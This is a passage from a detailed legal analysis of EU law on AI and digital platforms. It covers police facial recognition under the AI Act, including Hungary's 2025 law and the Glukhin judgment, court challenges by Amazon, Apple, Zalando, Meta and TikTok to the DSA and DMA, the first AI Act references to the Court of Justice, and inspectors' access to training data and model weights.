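- **Necessity.** The police would have to show that milder methods would not do as well, such as giving officers a photograph or searching only the recordings from one entrance. The approving authority needs the expected number of false alerts to judge this, and Article 5 does not expressly require the police to supply it.
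- **Balance.** Staff can check an airline match at a desk before the passenger knows anything about it. In a station they have a minute or two before the person leaves, so a false match may lead to officers stopping an innocent traveller in front of other people. With 100 false alarms in ten hours, they would face one every six minutes.

Errors also affect racial groups unequally. Eight of the ten people in London's false alerts were Black. The number is small, but a court would take the disparity seriously under Article 21 of the Charter, and a national law that does not require the police to measure such differences would be hard to defend.

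However accurate the software becomes, the cameras will still scan 99,995 people whom nobody suspects. The Court treats automated analysis as an intrusion into the privacy of everyone whose data it covers, so even a system that made no errors would need to be justified. As accuracy improves, critics will have to rely more on this objection and less on error rates.

### Hungary

Hungary came closest to testing the AI Act's ban. On 18 March 2025 its parliament passed amendments within 24 hours and without consultation. They effectively banned Pride marches, made attending one an infraction, and allowed the police to use face recognition for any infraction, including jaywalking. Simon, Iwańska, Jakubowska and colleagues (2025) analysed the law for four civil liberties groups in *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights*.

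The police send a still image to the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences. Its system compares the face with a register of templates made from identity cards, passports and driving licences, among other records, and returns the five closest matches. The police then decide which of the five, if any, is the person in the picture, and this decision matters because at least four of them will usually be the wrong person.

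Simon and colleagues argue that this breaks the AI Act because attending a banned march is not one of the 16 offences and none of the other exceptions fits. Their case depends on showing that the system works in real time. The Commission's guidelines treat identification as real-time unless the delay is so long that the person has probably left. From its reading of the legislation, the group believes that officers at a demonstration can connect directly to the system and get results within moments. It asked the police to confirm this and the AI Office to find out. If the police process the images days later, the ban does not apply, and Article 26(10) does not yet apply either.

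The Charter complaint does not depend on timing. *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, is the strongest authority for it. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of an activist awaiting trial. The police found pictures of him on Telegram, identified him, and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him for demonstrating without notifying the authorities. The European Court found violations of his rights to private life and free expression. It regarded face recognition as highly intrusive, especially when used live, and saw no pressing need to use it against a peaceful protester.

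They also accepted that the police had probably used face recognition, although Glukhin could not prove it. Russian law did not require the police to record its use, and the government offered no other explanation of how officers had found him so quickly. This helps anyone who suspects a scan but has no document to prove it. Under Article 52(3) of the Charter, rights that correspond to those in the European Convention must give at least the same protection, so EU judges would have to take *Glukhin* into account. But the judgment is of limited use to someone challenging a search for a murder suspect, because much of its reasoning relied on the protest being harmless and the offence minor.

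About twenty EU governments called on Hungary in May 2025 to revise its amendments. The police banned that year's Budapest Pride, but a huge crowd marched anyway, and the police later said they would not take action against the participants. No one therefore had a fine to contest, so Hungarian judges had little occasion to refer a question to the EU Court of Justice.

In April 2026 the Court of Justice found that the provision of Hungary's child protection law that the Pride ban relied on was contrary to EU law, and a new government took office that spring. The police accepted the plans for the 2026 march in May, but HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) reported that the face recognition rules were still in force in June. Six organisations asked the government to restore the earlier version of the face recognition law and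 then consult the public on how serious an offence should be before the police may use the technology.

In October parliament voted to remove the anti-LGBTQ+ provisions, according to Euronews' *Hungary MPs vote to cut anti-LGBTQ+ legislation from Orbán-era law* (2026), and the Commission welcomed their removal. The face recognition rules are in a different act, and it is unclear whether lawmakers have repealed them. Human Rights Watch's *Reforms to Hungary's Anti-LBGT Laws Welcome, but More to Do* (2026) had warned in September that the reforms were incomplete. As of early December 2026, there were no reports that the Commission had opened infringement proceedings over face recognition itself. If the rules are still in force, a government could use them against any other group whose demonstrations it dislikes.

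### The Czech Republic and other countries

Czech police switched off the face recognition cameras at Prague airport in 2025, and the Czech digital rights group IuRe credited the AI Act. The Act's ban can evidently change police practice without a court case.

Preuss (2026), a Czech lawyer, reported in *Real-life application of AI Actu in practice* what he called the first decision on biometric identification under the Act. He says the court considered whether the place was open to the public, how precisely the police had limited the area and time, whether a less intrusive method would do, and what safeguards existed. Those are the right questions under Article 5(3). But his report is weak evidence of how judges will apply the exceptions. He names neither the court nor the outcome, and he describes recital 35 as a rule about weighing the circumstances of each case, when it deals with approval,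 urgency and deletion.

Governments have been slow to pass the laws they need to use these exceptions. EDRi wrote in 2024 that no EU country had explicitly allowed live face recognition in public, and saw strong support for a full national ban in Austria and Germany. Sweden's government, which had backed France in the negotiations, has since proposed a law to allow it. The Future of Privacy Forum expects practice to vary widely between countries, because each parliament chooses its own purposes, offences and approving authority. The police also need an impact assessment for every deployment, and the Commission had not yet published its template.

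As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a national court asking the Court of Justice about Article 5(1)(h) or Article 26(10). A referral needs a real dispute, and few people will have one until more governments pass laws authorising biometric identification and the police make arrests under them. Courts in countries such as Belgium, where associations can challenge a new law directly, might refer a question sooner. The first question will probably be about what the Act means, such as how long a delay turns a live scan into a search of recordings, because a judge who doubts a national law can set it aside without asking whether the AI Act is valid.

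## 2025 to 2026: companies challenge EU digital laws, and the first AI Act cases arrive

Most claimants in the surveillance cases wanted more protection, whereas an AI developer challenging the AI Act would usually want less regulation. The best guide to how judges would respond to such a developer is a group of cases that large online companies have brought since 2023, concerning two EU laws from 2022. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to deal with illegal content and other harms, and gives the largest platforms extra duties. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes competition rules on a few powerful companies, which it calls gatekeepers.

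Under both laws the Commission addresses decisions to individual companies, which can challenge them in the General Court and add a plea of illegality.

| Case | Rule attacked | Rights or principles invoked | How closely the judges reviewed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zalando, 3 September 2025 | The DSA's test for very large platforms | Legal certainty, equal treatment, proportionality | Mostly a dispute over how to count users | Dismissed; Zalando has appealed |
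| Meta and TikTok, 10 September 2025 | Decisions setting their supervisory fees under the DSA | No Charter right decided the case | Whether the Commission had used the right kind of act | Decisions annulled, but kept in effect for a time |
| Amazon, 19 November 2025 | Article 33(1) of the DSA and the duties it triggers | Charter Articles 7, 11, 16, 17 and 20 | Manifest error for business freedom, strict necessity for confidential information | Dismissed; Amazon and the Commission have both appealed |
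| Apple, 8 July 2026 | Article 6(7) of the DMA, on interoperability | Property above all | Not at all | Plea inadmissible, actions dismissed |

### Amazon: two standards in one judgment

In April 2023 the Commission designated Amazon's online store as a very large online platform, one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Amazon did not dispute its user number, which it had published itself, but argued that the threshold in Article 33(1) was unlawful because it subjected marketplaces to duties that breached the Charter. Very large platforms must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, pay for an independent audit, and offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling. They must also publish a register of their advertisements and give researchers access to data.

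In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), the General Court of the European Union readily accepted that these duties limit the freedom to conduct a business in Article 16 of the Charter, since they cost money and force companies to reorganise. But the judges asked only whether the rule was "manifestly inappropriate" to its aim, because lawmakers had broad discretion to make the political, economic and social choices behind it in a complex field.

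This standard removes most of the necessity step from the proportionality test. Amazon argued that lawmakers had milder options, an argument that had succeeded against the rule on publishing farm subsidies. The judges replied that having a milder option available does not by itself establish a breach of Article 16. They considered Amazon's alternatives anyway and found that none would work as well.

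Several of Amazon's other arguments would be familiar to an AI developer:

- **The label.** Amazon said that marketplaces cannot cause systemic risk because, unlike banks, they do not form a system. The judges answered that the DSA means risks to society as a whole. Amazon's own advertising rules, which ban political content and pictures of children cycling without helmets, did not help it, since they suggested that sellers might post such things.
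- **The threshold.** Amazon called a bare number of users too crude and suggested qualitative criteria, or a presumption that companies could rebut. The judges accepted that looking at platforms one by one would take longer and cost more.
- **The evidence.** Amazon said that the Commission's impact assessment had underestimated the costs. The judges held that lawmakers do not always need an impact assessment and are not bound by one, so mistakes in it do not make a law disproportionate.
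- **The cost.** Amazon produced no estimate of what it would cost to change its systems. The judges added that consumer protection can justify even heavy costs.

The argument about the threshold would be even weaker against the AI Act, which already contains something like the rebuttable presumption that Amazon wanted. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but the developer may argue that its model is an exception.

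Amazon's claims about property and equal treatment also failed. Administrative burdens do not deprive anyone of property, and where lawmakers have broad discretion, they may treat companies differently unless the distinction is arbitrary or manifestly inappropriate. The duty to offer recommendations without profiling limited Amazon's freedom of commercial expression, but the judges thought lawmakers could put consumers' choice first.

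Amazon's confidentiality argument fared better, at least formally. Article 7 of the Charter also protects a company's confidential business information, so the judges asked whether the advertising register and the researchers' access were *strictly* necessary, as they do in surveillance cases.

The judges upheld both duties. Earlier case law lets authorities intrude further into business activities than into other parts of private life. Advertising brought in only 7% of Amazon's revenue, and the register leaves out how successful an advertisement was, which Amazon considered the most sensitive information. Researchers receive confidential data only after an authority makes a reasoned request, and they must show they can protect it. A platform can ask the authority to change a request that would endanger trade secrets. The judges also noted that Amazon had suggested no alternative to the researchers'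 access.

The judges did not require the DSA to specify how researchers must secure the data. They accepted a rule that researchers describe their precautions and show that these are adequate. The 2014 ruling on phone records was much stricter, criticising EU lawmakers for leaving the data security rules too vague.

The register can also name private individuals who pay for advertisements, and anyone can search it. The registers of company owners had failed in court in 2022 because they were open to the public. In this case the judges replied that the individuals had chosen to advertise on a very large platform, and could set up a company if they wanted to keep their names off the register. People whose photographs or posts end up in an AI company's training data have not made a similar choice, so this reasoning would not apply to them.

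During the case, the president of the General Court suspended Amazon's duty to publish the register, but the Court of Justice overturned that order on 27 March 2024, as Agence Europe reported.

*Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations* (Tar, 2026) reports that Amazon has appealed against the judgment. The Commission has also appealed, even though it won. It argues that the judges should not have let Amazon use a plea of illegality against some of the provisions, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026). As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a ruling on either appeal.

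### Apple: the right argument against the wrong decision

The Commission's objection succeeded in Apple's case. The Commission had designated Apple as a gatekeeper in September 2023 for the App Store, the Safari browser and iOS, the iPhone's operating system. Article 6(7) of the DMA then required Apple to let other companies' products work with iOS features that its own products use. Apple argued that this duty was disproportionate and breached its fundamental rights, above all the right to property.

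In *Apple Inc. v European Commission* (2026), the General Court of the European Union refused to consider the argument. A plea of illegality can challenge only a provision that forms the basis of the contested decision or has a direct legal connection with it. The designation decision was based on Article 3 of the DMA, and its reasoning did not mention Article 6(7). The DMA itself automatically imposes the duty to open up iOS on a designated gatekeeper.

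Apple argued that it would have to wait until the Commission accused it of breaking the law before it could test the rule, which would deny it the effective remedy in Article 47 of the Charter. The judges disagreed, because a gatekeeper can ask the Commission to check whether its measures comply. If the Commission finds them insufficient, it can adopt a decision specifying what the company must do, without finding an infringement. The company can then challenge Article 6(7) in an action against that decision.

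The Commission has already adopted such a decision for iOS, and Apple sued over it in May 2025. That case was still pending in the summer of 2026, according to *DMA*, a page by the Free Software Foundation Europe, which intervened on the Commission's side. The foundation's *Legal Corner* (2026) describes the July judgment as a failed attack on interoperability. That is accurate but incomplete, because the General Court never decided whether the duty complies with the Charter. Crofts (2026) gives a more accurate description in the title *EU's gatekeeper law survives 'illegality' attack; Apple will get another swing*.

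The judges also refused to hear Apple's complaint about how the Commission had classified iMessage, because the classification alone imposed no duties. The deadline for Apple to appeal was mid-September, and there were no reports that it had appealed.

It is hard to see why Amazon got a full Charter review and Apple got none, since both were attacking duties that followed from a designation. The difference is that Amazon attacked the rule on who must be designated, arguing that the duties made that rule unlawful, while Apple attacked the duty directly. The judges in Apple's case did not mention the Amazon judgment on this point. The Commission's appeal should show whether framing a challenge as Amazon did is enough to get a law reviewed.

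The answer will affect AI developers because the AI Act has a similar two-stage structure. The Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, and the developer must then evaluate the model and reduce the risks. If Amazon's approach is upheld, a developer could challenge those duties as soon as the Commission designates its model, by arguing that the classification rule is unlawful. Otherwise it would probably have to wait for an order or a fine before it could sue, and in the meantime comply or risk a penalty.

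### Counting users, and the wrong kind of act

Zalando, a German fashion retailer, argued mainly about facts. It sells its own goods, but it counts as a platform only because it also lets partner companies sell on its site. According to Slaughter and May's *Zalando loses its challenge against DSA VLOP designation*, the company estimated from the value of its partners' sales that only about 30 million users should count. The General Court allowed the Commission to count everyone, because Zalando could not tell which users had seen partners' products. The Law Society of Ireland's *Court dismisses Zalando's EU challenge* reports that the court also rejected the company's arguments that the rules themselves violated legal certainty, equal treatment and proportionality.

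Zalando appealed on 13 November 2025. MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) lists six grounds, including ones on the burden of proof and the rights of defence. None concerns the freedom to conduct a business, which suggests that the company's lawyers thought an argument based on it was unlikely to succeed.

Apple lost a similar argument over whether its five app stores were one service or several. The Wolters Kluwer blog post *The General Court Rejects Apple's Appeal on its Designation Decision* criticises the judges for deferring to the Commission without clarifying what evidence would be enough to rebut the Commission's reasoning. An AI developer disputing how much computing power went into a model might face the same difficulty.

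Meta and TikTok are the only companies in this group to have won. Very large platforms pay the Commission an annual supervision fee, based partly on their number of users. The Commission had calculated user numbers with a common method, which it attached to each company's fee decision. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the two cases, the method was an essential element of the fee and belonged in a *delegated act*. The Commission adopts such acts to supplement a law, and the Parliament or the Council can block them.

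The victory was small because the judges found nothing wrong with the duty to pay and kept the decisions in effect while the Commission corrected the procedure. The Commission said it would adopt a delegated act and new decisions. Meta hopes for a fairer formula. It complained in The Star's *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate* (2025) that loss-making companies pay nothing, however many users they have.

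Still, this may be the most useful precedent for an AI company challenging a particular decision. The AI Act also leaves some technical matters to delegated acts, including changes to the threshold for systemic risk. If the Commission settled such a matter in a decision about one developer, the developer could argue that the Commission had bypassed the Parliament and the Council. The judges do not give the Commission broad discretion over which procedure to follow.

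### Does the standard depend on who is complaining?

The Amazon judgment shows that the right invoked determines how strictly EU judges review a law. The judges applied a lenient standard when Amazon complained of a burden and a strict one when it complained of disclosure, even where both complaints concerned the same duties. The results also fit fairly well with the view that judges defer to lawmakers who regulate large companies and are strict when a law exposes individuals' data, but that view doesn't explain why one company's complaints received both standards.

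An AI developer would therefore do better to complain about disclosure than about cost. The advantage is limited, though, because the judges applied the strict test much more gently in Amazon's case than in the farm subsidy case. In 2010 the EU institutions had to show that they had considered milder options, but in 2025 the judges held it against Amazon that it had not proposed any for the researchers' access.

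Individuals sometimes lose even under the strict test, as they did in the rulings on fingerprints and on illegal downloads. Strict review can also help people in business when the information deserves special protection, such as conversations with a lawyer, which have a status that trade secrets lack. In December 2022 the Court struck down part of an EU tax directive that made lawyers notify other advisers of their reporting duties, because the notice revealed that a client had consulted the lawyer.

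An AI developer would still have better arguments than Amazon had. The judges stressed that the register covered a small part of Amazon's business and left out the most sensitive information. Neither would be true if an authority demanded a developer's most valuable model, which may account for most of the company's value. Judges might then look more closely at who receives the material and how they protect it, although disclosure to an official inspector is easier to justify than publication in a register.

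All of this rests largely on one judgment of the lower court, and the Court of Justice could change it on appeal.

### The first references on the AI Act

The first questions about the AI Act to reach the Court of Justice came from two ordinary disputes in the Sofia District Court in Bulgaria. Both concern Article 86, which gives a person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation relies on certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision about them. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

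The first case, C-806/24, began when a mobile operator, Yettel, sued a customer over unpaid phone bills. The customer argued that Yettel's automated billing fell under Article 86, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). On 25 November 2024 the Sofia court sent the CJEU 17 questions, which the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) sets out in full. The court asks whether the customer has a right to know which algorithm calculates the bill and what data go into it. It also asks whether a judge may demand the "black box data, the source code and the algorithm" from the company, whether a human judge must be able to review the automated result, and whether companies that run such systems need to bring in legal professionals of good character. Many of the other questions are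 about consumer law, such as how much a company can charge for ending a contract early.

Article 86 seems unlikely to help this customer. Billing software is not on the Act's high-risk list, and a program that multiplies minutes by a tariff is probably not AI. Data protection law may help more, if the bill counts as an automated decision. In February 2025 the Court ruled in the case of an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a contract because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show them to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

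In the second case, C-245/25, one insurance company is suing another. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* explains that the court's expert wrote a report using software not intended for the EU market. He adapted the software to European standards and checked its results against his own knowledge. The Sofia court has asked ten questions, including whether such software is high-risk, whether an expert's check is enough human oversight, and whether he must account for every calculation the program made.

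The high-risk list covers AI used by a judicial authority, or on its behalf, to research and interpret facts and law. According to EU Law Radar, a literal reading excludes the expert, because he is not a judicial authority. It suggests that the Court could borrow from *SCHUFA* (2023), which held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. But the literal reading is less clear than that, since a court-appointed expert arguably acts on the court's behalf. If the software is high-risk, the Act could treat the expert as its provider for adapting it to a new purpose, and few individual experts could meet a provider's duties.

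Both cases may have come too early. None of the Act applied when the Sofia court sent the first reference. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it depends on the high-risk list, and the AI Omnibus has postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The Court may reject the questions as hypothetical because the parties could not yet have had the Article 86 right. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) concludes that neither case can succeed on Article 86 for now.

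The Sofia court evidently saw the difficulty. In the insurance case, it asked whether a national court may refer a question about a regulation that is in force but does not yet apply, and whether the Act covers legal relationships that began earlier and still have effects afterwards. EU law normally applies new rules to the future effects of existing situations, but not to situations that are already complete. An old phone bill looks complete, while the insurance case is slightly stronger because the court has not yet given the judgment that would rely on the expert's report.

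Neither reference concerns the AI Act's validity. The Charter appears in the Yettel questions only as a reason to read Article 86 generously. The Court's answers could still lead to challenges to the Act. Companies are likely to invoke their trade secrets if judges may demand source code. If judges may not, a person harmed by an opaque system could argue that Article 86 is too weak to satisfy the right to a remedy in Article 47 of the Charter. The Court could avoid both challenges by following its credit-check ruling and letting the judge see material that the other party may not see.

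As of early December 2026, there were no reports of an opinion or judgment in either case, or of any reference questioning the Act's validity. Such a reference could come before December 2027. In the 2002 tobacco case, the Court agreed to review a directive before the deadline for implementing it, because British law let manufacturers challenge the government's plan to do so. A company in a country with similar rules could try to challenge the high-risk duties early in the same way.

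## 2026: inspectors' access to training data and models

The obvious rules for an AI developer to challenge over disclosure are those in the AI Act that let officials demand documents, training data, source code and sometimes the model itself. People whose data is in the training sets could object too.

### Models and systems

The Act gives officials one set of powers over general-purpose models and another over AI systems, the finished products that people use. ChatGPT is a system, and the language model behind it is a general-purpose model. Only the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can use the powers over models in Articles 91 and 92. Article 74 gives national authorities powers over systems. Since the AI Omnibus, Articles 75a to 75d have given the AI Office its own version of those powers for the systems it supervises, such as a chatbot that runs on its developer's own model.

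| | General-purpose models | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 91 and 92 | 74, and 75a to 75d for the AI Office |
| Training data | A description; access to the data itself is unclear | Full data sets, for high-risk systems |
| Source code | As part of an evaluation | For high-risk systems, as a last resort |
| The model or system itself | Remote access, model weights, hosting servers | Access and explanations, if the AI Office orders them |
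| Visits to offices | No | Yes |
| Fines for refusing the AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, or €15 million if that is more | The same ceiling, plus daily penalties |

### What officials can see

National market surveillance authorities, which check that products follow the rules, can have "full access" to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, according to the European Commission's *Article 74*. The access must be relevant and limited to what the authority needs. Where appropriate, it can be remote, for example through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one program query another. An authority can see source code only on a reasoned request, if it needs the code to assess the system and its checks of the data and documents have failed to settle the matter.

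This order protects companies better than it protects the people in the data. Inspectors must try milder methods before they open source code, which contains trade secrets but rarely any personal data. They may go straight to training data, which can contain thousands of medical records. In practice they will usually have to, because they must check the data before asking for the code. Neither power will matter much before 2 December 2027, when the first high-risk rules start to apply.

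Equality bodies, data protection authorities and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents under Article 77 if they show that they need them for their own work. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus, they now ask the market surveillance authority, which must get the documents from the company if necessary. If the documents do not show whether a system breaches people's rights, the public bodies can ask the authority to organise a test.

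Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets and source code (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 78*). Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, which they must secure and delete when they no longer need it. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) interprets model developers' duties as graduated, with the most sensitive information going to the smallest audience. The public gets only a summary of the training content.

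Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request the technical documentation that model developers must keep, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. According to the consolidated text that Osborne Clarke published, this documentation does not contain the training data but describes it, including its type and origin, the number of data points, and how the developer obtained, selected and cleaned them.

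If that information is insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate systemic risks, it can evaluate the model, with outside experts if it wishes (European Commission's *Article 92*). Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators may get access to the source code, the hosting servers and the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training and needs to run). They may inspect and modify the state of the system while they interact with the model. They can also get every level of access that the developer's employees have.

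Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 mentions training data sets. The Commission could argue that "any additional information" includes them, or that employees' access to a model extends to its data. A developer would reply that Article 91 covers only information about the data, that Article 92 covers only the model, and that lawmakers would have named data sets, as they did in Article 74, if they had meant to include them. The developer's reading seems better, at least for personal data, because the Court of Justice requires clear and precise rules for serious intrusions into privacy.

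If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, *Article 75* of the Act requires the AI Office to supply, within 30 days, the information it considers relevant.

### Inspections under the AI Omnibus

For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can ask for information by simple request or by decision. A company may decline a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. A company that refuses to comply with a decision can be fined. The AI Office can also order a company to explain a system or to keep data it might otherwise delete.

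Officials can enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If a company obstructs the officials, national authorities must help them, with the police if necessary. The AI Office can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of refusal, which is up to about €2.7 million a day for a company with yearly sales of €20 billion.

Recital 33 of the European Parliament and Council's regulation states that the AI Office must comply with the Charter when it uses these powers. This creates no new duty, because Article 51 of the Charter already binds the Commission, but it gives judges another reason to read the powers narrowly. The recital also states that the AI Office may not rely on a general power to avoid the conditions lawmakers have set for a related power.

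### Offices and emails

Companies have contested inspections since long before the Charter, mostly in competition cases, and Article 75a closely follows that case law. In 1987 the chemical company Hoechst refused to let Commission officials search its offices for evidence of a plastics cartel unless they had a court warrant. The Court of Justice held in *Hoechst* (1989) that the inviolability of the home protected private dwellings but not company offices. It also held that officials could not intervene arbitrarily or disproportionately, and that they had to respect national rules on warrants if a company resisted.

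The European Court of Human Rights later extended the protection of the home to business premises, and the EU judges took account of this in *Roquette Frères* (2002). A national judge who authorises force must check that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask the Commission for explanations. The judge may not demand the Commission's file or decide whether the inspection is necessary, because only the EU courts can review that. Article 75a(4) repeats nearly all of this, so a company that challenged it on these points would be challenging settled case law.

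The AI Office needs a warrant only where national law requires one. In *Deutsche Bahn* (2015), a competition case, the railway company argued that the Commission must always have a warrant. The Court disagreed, because full judicial review afterwards can make up for the missing warrant, but the company won on another ground. Before the first inspection, which concerned electricity prices, the Commission had told its officials about a separate suspicion against one of the group's subsidiaries. They found documents about it, and the Commission then ordered two more inspections. The Court annulled those two decisions because officials may use what they come across by chance, but may not look for evidence outside the stated subject of an inspection.

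That ruling could cause trouble for the AI Office, which may enter offices to check a system but has no power under Articles 91 and 92 to do so for a model. The same staff often work on both. If officials came to inspect a chatbot and copied files on how the developer had assessed the underlying model's risks, the developer could argue that they had evaded the limits of Articles 91 and 92. The AI Office would answer that the model is part of the chatbot. The judges would have to examine the wording of the inspection decision and what the officials had been looking for.

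Article 75a also lets the AI Office use its powers before it opens an investigation, and does not expressly require suspicion before an inspection. In competition law, the Commission needs reasonable grounds for suspicion before it inspects. The EU courts would probably read the same condition into the Act, especially because Article 75a lets a national judge ask for the AI Office's grounds for suspicion.

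Emails raise a harder question because Article 7 of the Charter expressly protects communications. In *Imagens Médicas Integradas* and two related cases, Portugal's competition authority had seized employees' emails with approval from a public prosecutor instead of a judge. The companies had a good argument, since the Court had held in *Prokuratuur* that a prosecutor could not approve police access to phone records. But Advocate General Laila Medina advised in June 2024 that the Charter does not require a judge's prior approval, as long as the law sets strict limits and a court can review the seizure afterwards. The cases can reasonably be distinguished because competition officials read a company's emails to learn what the company did, whereas the police use phone records to learn about a person.

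The judges may demand more than an Advocate General does. If they ruled that inspectors always need prior approval to copy emails, Article 75a(4) would be open to challenge, because it requires approval only where national law does. The judges could avoid striking the article down by interpreting it to require prior approval whenever inspectors copy emails.

Officials can enter premises only in the EU. If a developer's engineers and servers are in California, its offices in Dublin or Paris may have little more than sales and legal staff. Written requests and remote access will therefore matter more for most of the largest models.

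### Requests for documents and answers

In 2020 the Commission ordered Facebook, now Meta, to hand over internal documents that matched long lists of search terms. The company objected that the search would catch irrelevant and very personal material, such as employees' medical information. The president of the General Court partly suspended the order until the Commission agreed to a virtual data room for sensitive documents. A few officials could examine the documents there with Meta's lawyers present and add only the relevant ones to the file.

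With that data room in place, the General Court dismissed Meta's action in *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (2023). It accepted that a broad search will catch some irrelevant documents and found that the data room protected employees' privacy well enough. Meta appealed, so the Court of Justice will make the final decision on both points. The AI Act's rules on requests don't provide for a similar data room for sensitive personal data, and the AI Office would be wise to set one up before anyone sues.

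Courts are more likely to annul a request for being vague than for being broad. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016) the Court annulled a demand for information from a cement maker because the Commission had not clearly explained what it suspected. The AI Office must state the purpose of every request, and a phrase such as "to assess compliance" would probably be too general for a demand backed by a fine.

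Companies have only a limited right not to incriminate themselves. Under *Orkem* (1989), the Commission can demand documents and factual answers but cannot make a company admit an infringement. It may ask an AI developer which tests the company ran before release, but not why the company broke its duty to assess the risks. This gives developers little protection, because the Act requires them to document their risk assessments, which the Commission can then request. The Court held in *DB v Consob* (2021) that individuals have a fuller right to silence when their answers could expose them to punishment of a criminal nature. Fines under the AI Act usually fall on companies, so an engineer questioned by an inspector will rarely be able to rely on that right.

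### A remedy in time

At Spain's request, Luxembourg's tax authority ordered a company and a bank to supply information about an artist's contracts and accounts. Luxembourg law gave nobody a right to challenge the orders in court. In *État luxembourgeois v B* (2020), the Court of Justice held that this breached Article 47 of the Charter, because anyone who receives an order backed by a penalty must be able to contest it without having to disobey it first.

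Article 75a meets that standard, since a decision demanding information must mention the right to judicial review. Article 91 is less clear because it does not mention review, although the developer "shall supply" the information and risks a fine if it does not. Judges could solve this by treating any request that exposes a developer to a fine as a decision the developer can challenge. For access to models, the European Commission's implementing regulation already provides for a formal decision.

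A developer may win its case only after officials have seen its secrets, because an action before the EU courts does not suspend a demand. The developer has to ask the president of the General Court to suspend it, as Meta did.

In proceedings that may lead to a fine, a developer also has a right to see the Commission's file, but only after it receives the preliminary findings. It gets the documents mentioned in the findings, with other people's secrets blacked out. A few outside lawyers and experts can usually read the rest without redactions, as long as they don't tell their client what they read. The developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. These limits are tight for a dispute about how a model behaves, but the Commission can extend the deadline. EU courts have long accepted similar arrangements in competition cases.

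### Trade secrets

If the AI Office asked for a developer's model weights, the developer could rely on the strict test from the Amazon case, but the AI Office could cite the duty of confidentiality in Article 78.

The safeguards on outside experts are weaker. Before appointing one, the Commission must consider any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months and check the expert's security arrangements. The expert must stay independent during the appointment. But the regulation has no rule about the Commission's experts later working for a competitor, whereas the outside lawyers and experts who read the file for a developer must report such moves for three years. The treaty's duty of secrecy covers what experts disclose, but a rival would still want to employ someone who had studied a competitor's weights. The developer can object to an expert only for lacking the required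 expertise or independence.

The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. It has good reason to, because a developer that knows which tests the evaluators run could train its model to pass them. But without a log, the developer may never be able to prove that someone copied its weights. A court might find the rule proportionate only if somebody else, such as an independent third party, kept the record. The regulation neither requires this nor prevents the Commission from arranging it.

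Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies may also use trade secrecy as a pretext, claiming it for basic functions of a system and so frustrating the Act's transparency rules. Article 78 governs what inspectors may do with the information they obtain, but does not entitle companies to withhold it. Controlling how inspectors use the information is the better way to deal with the risk to trade secrets.

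Developers could also challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures before it opens proceedings. The Commission can keep a model off the market if it sees a prima facie infringement and a risk of serious damage. The Act lets the Commission set "detailed arrangements" and procedural safeguards through such implementing regulations. A developer could argue that a power to block a model goes beyond "arrangements", and that lawmakers had to grant it themselves. Meta and TikTok won on a similar point about their supervision fees. The Commission would reply that Article 93 of the Act already lets it ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The deadline for a direct action against the implementing regulation was 14 October 2026, but a developer could still raise the point through a plea of illegality.

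### The people in the data

Under the 2014 ruling on phone records, an inspector who examines a training set intrudes on people's privacy separately from the company that collected the data. This intrusion is often mild, because the inspector is checking whether the data is accurate and representative, not looking into individuals. But "full access" to a hospital's records still lets strangers read what patients told their doctors.

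The closest ruling is *Valsts ieņēmumu dienests* (2022). Latvia's tax authority had asked the operator of a classified advertising website for details of every car advertised there, including the sellers' phone numbers, with fresh data each month and no end date. The Court held that the authority had to comply with the GDPR by specifying its purpose, taking only the data necessary for it, and collecting for no longer than necessary. The Court ruled out general and undifferentiated collection, and told the authority to consider whether it could target particular advertisements.

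Recital 31 of the GDPR may be even more awkward for inspectors. Under it, authorities' requests for personal data should be reasoned and occasional, and "should not concern the entirety of a filing system". A labelled set of patient records looks like a filing system, but a mass of text copied from the web probably isn't one, since nobody can look people up in it by fixed criteria.

The AI Act sets uneven limits on how authorities may use the information they collect. The AI Office may use what it collects under Article 75a only for the purposes of the Act. National authorities must report anything of potential interest to competition authorities, and the Act has no general ban on passing personal data to the police. Data protection law restricts such transfers, but a claimant would argue that the Act itself should contain the limit.

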